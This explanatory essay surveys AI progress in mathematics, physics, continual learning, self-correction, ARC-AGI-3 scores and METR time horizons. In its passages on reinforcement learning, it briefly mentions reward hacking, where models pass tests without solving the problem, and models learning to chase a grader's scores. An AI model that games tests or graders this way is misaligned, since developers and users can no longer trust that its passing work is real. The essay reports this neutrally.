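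The proof contained no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected a proof to need some. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relies on, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In Boden's terms it is combinational, and number theorists had failed to find the combination. So critics may be right that LLMs recombine existing ideas but wrong to assume that recombination can't produce major discoveries.

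On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, independent mathematicians had run several proof-checking programs on it and confirmed that every step was valid. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain it was correct, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

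The code could still prove something slightly different from the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean checks only the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported in late November that nobody outside Alpöge's team had announced confirming the statement. In early December, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the Clay Institute had not decided who would receive the prize if the proof held up, because its rules predate AI.

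Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he doesn't yet fully understand. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The proof therefore doesn't show that Claude could have chosen a fruitful approach by itself, but Alpöge's account suggests that it did more than routine work.

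It also isn't clear what kind of creativity the proof involved. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like this one because solving them should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A new type of mathematics would be the best evidence yet that a model had helped transform a field. Understanding AI reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains new ideas useful beyond this problem.

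Famous successes are also poor evidence of how often models succeed, because people rarely announce failures. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, a collection of 68 open problems, gives some idea of the success rate. In a September 2026 run with a fixed budget, AI systems solved two. That rate is low, but these were problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

### Physics and biology

The clearest success in physics began with a carefully chosen question. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and three other physicists had been unable to prove their conjecture about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and that an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution and checking it by hand. Strominger said they might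 have found the trick the next day or might never have found it.

Models are now very good at this kind of work when someone else supplies the question. Physicists wrote 50 unpublished research-level problems that would each take a leading expert most of a day. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news report on the test, says that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. In several cases the physicists marked Astra wrong and later found the mistake in their own solutions. But the problems tested known methods, and the report says models are still worse at choosing an important problem and recognising when to change direction.

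Models also appear to depend on having read about a subject. *InquiTree* (2026) tested agents on research steps from 30 published papers and found that they did worse on papers newer than their training data. Some of the models' cutoff dates were estimates, and the newer papers may have been harder, so the gap can't all be attributed to memory. The test appeared in June, before Astra and Opus 5.5.

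New theories are harder to judge than proofs. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity, after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. The theory reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the proposal a "publicity stunt". Physicists already have several mathematically sophisticated candidates for quantum gravity but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them, according to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026). Even if a model proposed the correct theory, physicists would not be able to confirm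 it for years.

Credit can be even harder to establish when the work happens in a conversation. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years, and that the group said it had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings were in the prompts, Claude may have contributed much less than the announcement suggested. The full conversations would show which ideas the researchers had supplied and which first appeared in Claude's replies.

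## Can a model learn from what happens after its training?

If the Copenhagen researchers did tell Claude about their enzyme work, Claude could use the information for the rest of that conversation, but the conversation didn't change its weights. People, by contrast, carry what they learn from one task to the next. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after training, without loss of earlier skills. LLM products have several substitutes for it, all imperfect.

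### Where a correction goes

Suppose Rosa uses an LLM to draft a museum newsletter. The model writes "Northgate Marina", and she tells it to use the old name, Fisher's Quay, because her readers dislike the new one. Her correction could reach later drafts in four ways.

A model can keep following an instruction while the instruction stays in its context window. The instruction disappears when the conversation ends, and sometimes sooner, because some products replace a long conversation with a summary to make room. Patel (2025), a podcaster, found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, often undid an improvement he and the agent had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

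The harness could also save the instruction "call it Fisher's Quay" as a note and paste it into every later prompt, but the note might leave out the reason for it. A month later, the model might write a cheerful article about the marina's redevelopment, though a human assistant would have guessed that this was a bad idea.

If the harness stores whole conversations, it can search them and add relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval. But when Rosa asks for an article about ferry times, the search may not return a conversation about a marina, so the model never receives the correction. Voss objects in *LLMs are not the Path to AGI* that neither long contexts nor retrieval permanently updates the model itself. He is right about this, though he sells a rival kind of AI.

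Finally, the developer might include the conversation in the training data for its next model. Rosa's sentence would then be a few tokens among trillions and would almost certainly have no noticeable effect. A strong effect would be worse, since most other users want the marina's official name. Retraining is good at adding knowledge that everyone needs, but Rosa's correction is useful only at her museum.

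### Employees who improve

Patel thinks this is a major reason large companies haven't handed more of their work to LLMs. He spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and told the model why, its next suggestions improved, but only until the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions to play from.

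The saxophone example exaggerates the problem, because much of what an office worker learns can be written down, while the muscle control for playing an instrument mostly can't. But his Claude Code example involved only text, and the information still got lost. His evidence is one person's experience with models from 2025. By February 2026 he rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips, and he was still hiring people to do it.

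AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. One reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers but says most jobs also depend on skills specific to one workplace, such as recognising a certain kind of cell in slides prepared by a particular laboratory's method.

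Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a different answer in his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said these environments are meant to get models to generalise, not to cover every skill. He compared this approach to the move from GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of text and generalised badly, to GPT-2, which learned from a broad one and did better. If he is right, using practice environments doesn't rule out models that later learn new tools by themselves.

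### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued to Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that LLMs are the wrong starting point for learning on the job. To learn from experience, a system needs feedback on whether it acted correctly. A chess program gets this from winning or losing. An LLM learns what a person would say in some situation, but in Sutton's view it gets no such feedback in ordinary use, because it has no goal in the world that would make one outcome better than another.

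He also denies that LLMs predict what will happen. He says the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. This is partly wrong, because pretraining text includes replies, consequences and the output of computer commands, and the model learns to predict those too. His better point is that a user's reply doesn't change the model's weights, even when it is very different from what the model would have predicted.

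Patel objected that reinforcement learning gives LLMs goals, such as solving olympiad problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned. But when a coding agent runs a program and sees it crash, it gets feedback that doesn't depend on human opinion. Reinforcement learning on such results supplies the goal and the feedback that Sutton says are missing, though only until training stops.

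Sutton thinks developers could never prepare a model for everything in advance, even if they kept adding training. Under what he calls the big world hypothesis, the world contains far more than any system can hold, including the habits of particular clients and colleagues, so an agent has to learn about its own part of the world while it is there.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) had been more hopeful about existing methods a few months earlier. Silver and Sutton proposed agents that learn over months or years from measured results. A language tutor, for example, could learn from its pupils' exam results rather than an expert's opinion of its lessons. They gave AlphaProof as an early example. This Google DeepMind system started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. They wrote that today's technology,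 with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation for such agents.

According to a footnote in their paper, learning by trial and error may happen by any means, including adaptation within the context window. Sutton has since taken a stricter view. When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* suggested that assistants learn through memories and context, he replied, "Their weights never change." By then he had co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. By the definition in his footnote, Rosa's model did learn for as long as it followed her correction, but it had no way to keep what it had learned.

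### How much data learning takes

The 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues, like Chollet, that a large collection of fixed skills isn't general intelligence. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. After imitating human games, AlphaStar played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. Some top players also suspected that its win rate stopped rising because opponents who met it repeatedly learned to beat it, while it couldn't learn from them.

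The figure of 2,500 doesn't apply to LLMs, although the post uses it for AI systems in general. AlphaStar was trained only on StarCraft, whereas people who take up the game already know what armies and walls are, and LLMs have been trained on text about both.

Language gives a more direct comparison. If a child hears 20,000 words a day, that makes 73 million words in ten years. A model trained on ten trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion words, has read roughly 100,000 times as much. The child's daily total is an assumption, but doubling it would still leave the model with about 50,000 times as many words. The model also learns about far more subjects than any ten-year-old, and the child, as LeCun stresses, learns from much besides words.

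Amodei calls the gap a puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. A network starts with random weights, while a baby's brain has a structure that evolution shaped, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's learning. This can explain only part of the difference, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to store what a model learns from trillions of tokens. Evolution can instead pass on a good way of learning, which critics say LLMs lack. Sutskever, once the best-known advocate of prediction as a route to understanding, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

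### Why not train on each day's conversations?

The obvious way to keep a model learning after training is to update its weights every night with the day's conversations. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

A network with two weights, a and b, can show how this happens. It multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. With a = 1 and b = 1, it gives the correct answer of 2 for the inputs (1, 1). Suppose it is then trained only on a new case, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, b has no effect on the answer, and training changes only a, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new case right but gives 4 for the old one. Training on both cases together would find a = 3 and b = −1, which satisfy both.

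An LLM uses the same weights for many tasks, and a day of conversations about newsletters doesn't show which of those weights it also needs for chemistry. Developers can mix old training data with the new, as in the two-weight example, but then every update takes more computation. They can also make smaller changes to the weights, but then the model learns less.

According to Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview, Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, his group's method. The method keeps resetting a small number of little-used units in the network. Its best-known published tests dealt mainly with a different problem, which is that networks trained for a long time gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton's group hasn't shown that continual backprop cures forgetting in a network the size of a frontier LLM.

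Nightly training would have other problems even if it caused no forgetting. Users are sometimes wrong, joking or malicious, and conversations rarely include a reliable grade of the model's answers. Training on a sentence also doesn't guarantee that the model can use the fact in it. Detkov and Thomson's models often learned related facts without being able to combine them.

### Learning inside the context window

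LLMs learn much faster from text in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. Amodei recalls giving an early model a list of houses with their sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern with a rough version of linear regression, the standard method of fitting a line to data, although it had never seen that list before.

Researchers understand parts of the mechanism. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dunmore" has appeared once and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dunmore". These heads form early in training, at the same time as models get much better at using context. The evidence that they cause the improvement is strong for small models and weaker for large ones.

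Copying can't explain the house-price example. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified transformer layer can make the same prediction as a model given one step of ordinary training on the examples in the prompt. They also found that small networks trained on such problems learned to do something very similar. So a network with fixed weights can carry out a learning procedure while processing a prompt. The result exists only in the network's activations, which the software discards when the conversation ends.

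Amodei thinks in-context learning may be nearly enough. He compares it to human learning on the job, but calls it "a little weaker and a little short term". A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person around 50 hours to read. He says Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it can read the code at the start of each task. He considers longer contexts an engineering problem.

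Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of past work, which few other jobs have. He also said that users find models get worse at using very long contexts, and Amodei attributed this partly to training on shorter ones. A model can also pick up errors from a long context, as Sinha and colleagues found when they filled conversations with wrong sums.

### Changing the weights in use

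Other researchers are trying to usefully change the weights themselves. Test-time training briefly trains a model on the problem it has to solve. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues did this in 2024 with ARC puzzles. They made extra practice examples from each puzzle by rotating and altering its grids, trained a small set of additional weights on them, and then let the model answer. Their model, which had 8 billion weights, solved 53% of a public set of puzzles. The additional weights were temporary, so the model didn't get better from one puzzle to the next.

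SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT published in 2025, makes more lasting changes. The model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passages correctly without the text in the prompt, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But as SEAL learned more passages one after another, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

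In November 2025, Google announced Nested Learning, an attempt to reduce this forgetting. Some parts of the network change quickly as text arrives, while others change slowly and preserve older knowledge. A test model called Hope did better than ordinary transformers of similar size at predicting text and finding details in long documents. Hope had at most 1.3 billion weights, and these tests don't show whether it would improve over months in a job.

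The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint in which an openly available model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights directly. The model received graded answers to practice problems in mathematics and could test each edit before submitting it. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In eight reported sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

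Researchers at Georgia Tech tested how well training can add new facts to a model. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, their benchmark, ParallelEvents, contains 41 invented scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup. Because the events are fictional, no model can have read about them. The team's method, Synapse, uses another LLM to turn the facts into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, then trains the model on them. After this training, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% after a competing method. For exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, looking them up in a database still worked better.

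At least one company already sells continual retraining. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up, connects an open model to a customer's software, collects feedback on the model's work and retrains it automatically. Its customers Harvey and Rogo use this to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. Inc. Russia doesn't report how much the models improve or what they forget. But the product is evidence that a deployed LLM can learn from its mistakes, at least in a narrow job with good feedback.

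### A limit of the models or of the products?

A transformer's design doesn't require its weights to stay fixed. Developers keep them fixed partly for convenience, since one set of weights can serve millions of users. A model that changed every night might also no longer behave as it did in safety tests. The self-editing model's developers want a person to approve every new version it makes of itself.

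Nobody yet knows how to update a model's weights quickly from a few examples without losing older skills, so the way companies run their products isn't the only reason weights stay fixed. But forgetting affects neural networks in general, so replacing LLMs with another kind of network wouldn't remove it. Fixed weights are an obstacle under a definition of AGI like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but they don't make LLMs a dead end if methods for learning after training can be made to work.

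The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel, argued that models and people differ in degree in how they learn. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as models do in reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he says they are improving at both.

Leaders of the main laboratories accept that continual learning is unsolved but disagree about how much it matters. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post from late 2025, reports that Hassabis named it as one of the things AGI still needs. Earlier that year he had listed long-term memory among the gaps and still put AGI three to five years away. The post objects that these research problems are decades old and that he gives no reason to expect solutions so soon. Amodei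 said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, though he thought most of the economic value would come without it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicted that a laboratory would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

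## Can language models solve real problems by trying, observing and revising?

A model that keeps nothing from one task to the next can still improve its work within a task. It can write a program, run it, read the error message and improve the program. Some critics doubted that LLMs would ever do this well, because the text they learn from rarely shows anyone doing it.

### What finished text leaves out

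In 2023 the software engineer Steve Newman argued in *Process vs. Product* that LLMs learn from people's finished work but hardly ever from the process of producing it. GPT-4's training data probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories but not how Arthur Conan Doyle devised their plots, and it included working programs but not the debugging. Similarly, a textbook author who realises halfway through a chapter that it depends on a later one has to change the outline, but readers of the finished book never see that revision. Newman concluded that LLMs were "a side track" on the way to human-level intelligence.

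He compared this with how schools teach long multiplication. Teachers give children a method and make them practise it, rather than just showing them that 3,523 × 5,573 = 19,633,679 and expecting them to see the pattern. GPT-4 got that multiplication wrong in all ten of Newman's attempts.

Text does record some of the steps people take to solve problems. The web has forum threads in which people hunt for a bug together, version histories of programs, and textbooks that explain long multiplication. But people don't write down most of their false starts. Newman described a Google tool that learned from programmers' sequences of edits and built up programs in sensible stages. Even that tool had no record of what a programmer was thinking during a five-minute pause.

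The alternative was to let a system attempt tasks itself and reward it when it succeeded, as DeepMind had done with its Go program AlphaGo. Newman doubted that this would work for most jobs, because nobody could easily grade a million novels. He said he would be proved wrong if, for example, LLMs became able to talk themselves through a complex process, perhaps after training on relevant examples. Developers have since achieved something close to this by rewarding successful attempts.

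### One repair, turn by turn

Suppose a library in Chicago finds that its software charges some readers a late fee for books they returned on the due date. It gives the problem to an agent, which works like this:

1. The model outputs a command to search the code for "late fee". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the context. It is a function that charges 25 cents for each day from the due date to the return date.
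2. The fault could be a simple counting error, so the model writes a test in which a book due on 10 May comes back on 10 May. The program correctly charges nothing, so the guess was wrong.
3. The model requests the records of the readers who complained. All of them returned their books after 7 p.m.
4. The model checks how the program stores times and finds that it uses Universal Time, which is five hours ahead of Chicago in May. A book returned at 8 p.m. on 10 May therefore counts as returned at 1 a.m. on 11 May. A test with that time produces the unwanted fee.
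5. The model changes the function so that it converts times to Chicago time first. The new test passes, but an older one crashes, because some old records have a date and no time.
6. The model adds a rule for those records and runs all the tests again. They pass, and it stops.

The weights stay the same throughout, but each result changes which command is likely to come next. Newman dismissed asking an LLM to list the steps of a task and then do them one by one, because a problem that calls for a different step can arise at any moment. An agent avoids this difficulty by choosing each step after it has the result of the last one.

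### Rewarding whole attempts

To train an agent with reinforcement learning, developers run it on a task like this many times and check each finished repair with tests the model hasn't seen. One widely used method, GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same task:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so there is no basis for favoring one attempt over another.

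This works without anyone writing down how to debug a program, because the model produces many processes and the tests determine which ones training reinforces. But the model gets only one grade for dozens of actions, a difficulty Newman foresaw. A successful attempt may include pointless detours, which training reinforces along with the useful steps. A model can also find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

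### Can a model find its own mistakes?

The library agent could rely on tests, but the models in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had only their own judgement. The researchers had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again.

| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
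| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting that self-correction helped had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. But each question has five options, and a model that guessed at random among the remaining options after each wrong answer would have reached about 88% with two more tries.

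A little algebra shows why reviewing can do harm. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, s the chance that a review spoils a right answer, and r the chance that it repairs a wrong one:

accuracy after review = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × r

The more accurate a model's first answers are, the more reliable its review has to be to avoid lowering accuracy. If 90% of the first answers are right, and the review corrects 30% of the wrong ones but spoils 5% of the right ones, accuracy falls to 88.5%. This happens even though the model is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. It would have to be nine times as likely to keep accuracy at 90%, and 21 times as likely to keep it at GPT-4's 95.5%.

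Asking several copies of a model to debate didn't solve the problem either. When each method used nine responses in total, copies of GPT-3.5 answered 83.0% of the mathematics questions correctly by debating and 88.2% by majority vote.

These results are from 2023, but their cause still matters. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models with written feedback, identifies feedback quality as the main bottleneck. A model reviewing its own work may miss the same errors it missed while writing, and rereading won't supply a fact it doesn't know.

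### Kambhampati's external checker

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed having something other than the language model check its solutions. They had tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, in which the solver must colour a set of points so that no two linked points share a colour. GPT-4 was as bad at checking solutions as at finding them. When it criticised its own work, its results got worse, because it sometimes produced a correct colouring, failed to recognise it and moved on to a wrong one.

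Kambhampati and his co-authors proposed a system in which an LLM suggests a plan and separate programs check it, for example for steps that are impossible in the current situation. The LLM receives any errors they find and tries again until a plan passes. If the checkers are correct, every plan that passes is correct too, but the system only produces a plan if the LLM suggests a correct one. Kambhampati and his co-authors reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. If its attempts were independent, a perfect checker would find a working plan among 15 attempts about 85% of the time.

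The drawback is that somebody has to build the checker, which is easy for arithmetic and possible for a delivery schedule. But Kambhampati and colleagues themselves give wedding plans as a case where people accept a plausible outline and never test whether it would work.

Much of the industry now uses some version of this idea. A coding agent's compiler and tests are external checkers, and so is Lean in the mathematical work. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best systems in the 2025 ARC competition also proposed solutions, checked them against feedback and repeated the process. Kambhampati's description of what LLMs need has therefore held up better than his claim that they can't plan. An agent that runs its own tests may still be planning, much as a person who uses a calculator is still doing mathematics.

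### Teaching a model to say "wait"

Kambhampati and colleagues also saw no reason to expect good criticism from LLMs unless they were trained on "corrections data" as well as correct data. This is Newman's argument applied to mistakes, and *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides the best evidence for it.

Tsui put the same error in two places. In one condition it was in the user's message, and in the other it was at the start of the model's own reply. Given 1 + 1 = 3 as the user's claim, a model corrected it. When its own reply began that way, it let the mistake stand. Because the error was identical, a model that corrected it in one place must have had the knowledge to correct it in the other. Tsui measured the gap like this:

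blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model that recovered from 80% of users' errors but only 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without reasoning training, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025.

The likely cause was the examples used for post-training. In ordinary collections, the typical answer contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hmm". In collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained between 30 and 170. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot without any training. So the models often had the ability to correct themselves but didn't use it, probably because the answers they had imitated rarely included corrections.

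This experiment makes the problem look easier than it is, because Tsui chose errors the models could recognise. When the models were shown their own mistakes as if someone else had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training models on artificial mistakes with corrections didn't teach them to fix their own, even when the artificial mistakes covered a wide range of plausible errors.

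Reinforcement learning works better because the model practises on its own mistakes. Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this in 2024 with a version of Gemini. Its second attempts at mathematics problems were 11.2 percentage points less accurate than its first before this training, and 4.4 points more accurate afterwards. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model rewarded only for correct answers in the right format had begun to stop and reconsider its approach without anyone showing it how.

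However, rewarding only the final answer is an inefficient way to teach self-correction. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) points out that very few of a model's attempts start wrong and end right, so it rarely has a successful correction to learn from.

### Work that nothing can grade automatically

All of this training depends on telling good attempts from bad ones. In his 2025 post *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise meaningfully beyond areas where attempts are easy to check. He expected models to become reliable tools for particular tasks and fail outside them. He was less certain about mathematics. He doubted that longer chains of thought would solve it, but wrote that if they did, his other predictions might be wrong too.

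Developers have tried to extend the method by using another model as the grader. They can write a list of requirements for each task, such as that a medical answer should mention when to see a doctor, and have the grader award points for each one the answer meets. This turns one vague judgement into several simpler ones. But a grader can check that an essay mentions a counterargument much more easily than it can check that the essay chose the right one. A model that trains against a grader long enough may also learn to get high scores rather than to write well.

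Skills learned on work that is easy to check could also carry over to work that isn't. For example, looking for evidence before settling on an explanation is useful in both debugging and history. When an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, its developers stressed that its long written proofs were hard to grade automatically. This is some evidence that training can go beyond simple answers, though mathematicians agree on whether a proof is correct far more often than critics agree on whether a novel is good.

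The newest evidence is mixed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's November tests of models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models still did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

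Those results support a weaker version of Ruthenis's prediction. They show that judgement lags behind, but not that it has stopped improving, and people also find it difficult to design a useful evaluation. Ruthenis also wrote that game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident, but that no longer describes the best models well.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the earlier puzzles with small turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four abilities the benchmark tests: exploring, modeling how the game works, setting goals, and planning. The player isn't told the rules or the objective and has to work out both by pressing buttons and seeing what changes.

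The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a player who wins by trying everything scores poorly. The scoring rule at launch squared the efficiency ratio, so a player who needed ten times as many actions as the human baseline on a level earned 1% instead of 10%. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public ones.

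| System | Date | Score on the non-public games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in its most thorough reasoning setting and with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could win.

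Its notes and programs show how it did this. In another setup, where it could write and run code, Astra played a maze game with guards. It began with a program for finding a way through the maze, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. By any ordinary standard, Astra was using trial and revision to work out rules that nobody had given it.

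ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### Model or harness?

The two Astra scores come from the same model on the same games. The difference lies in what the software keeps between moves.

OpenAI had already investigated this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the earlier conversation instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games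 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the explanation is plausible, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning switched off, well above its best score in the Standard harness. But the headline goes too far, because software that preserves a model's thoughts doesn't ensure that those thoughts are good. Sol had similar memory settings in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games.

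A more elaborate harness can make a larger difference. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, says that Nvidia researchers raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with a custom system that managed its memory and supervised its work. The summary doesn't say which games the researchers used or how much they tailored the system to those games.

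The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing models because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions. It also partly measures how well a model chooses what to write down. The 99.9% score is the relevant one for judging whether a system built around an LLM can learn an unfamiliar game, because the adapter preserves the model's work but doesn't include the rules of the game. Neither score is evidence of lasting learning across tasks.

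### How long a task can an agent finish?

Games last minutes or hours, while jobs last weeks. METR's "time horizon" is an attempt to put agents' abilities on a scale of human working time. It takes three steps:

1. People with the relevant skills do each task, and METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts the same tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

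With t for the time a person takes, h for the horizon and b for how steeply success falls, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so a horizon of four hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours. It doesn't mean the model works for four hours, as people often assume, or that it could replace someone for half a day.

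METR (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. In May 2026 it gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, and once a model solves most of them, the estimated task length at which it succeeds half the time depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR also described its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

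Other statisticians have checked the method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks taking thirty. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR bases its human times on successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon.

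### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success then decays like a radioactive element:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

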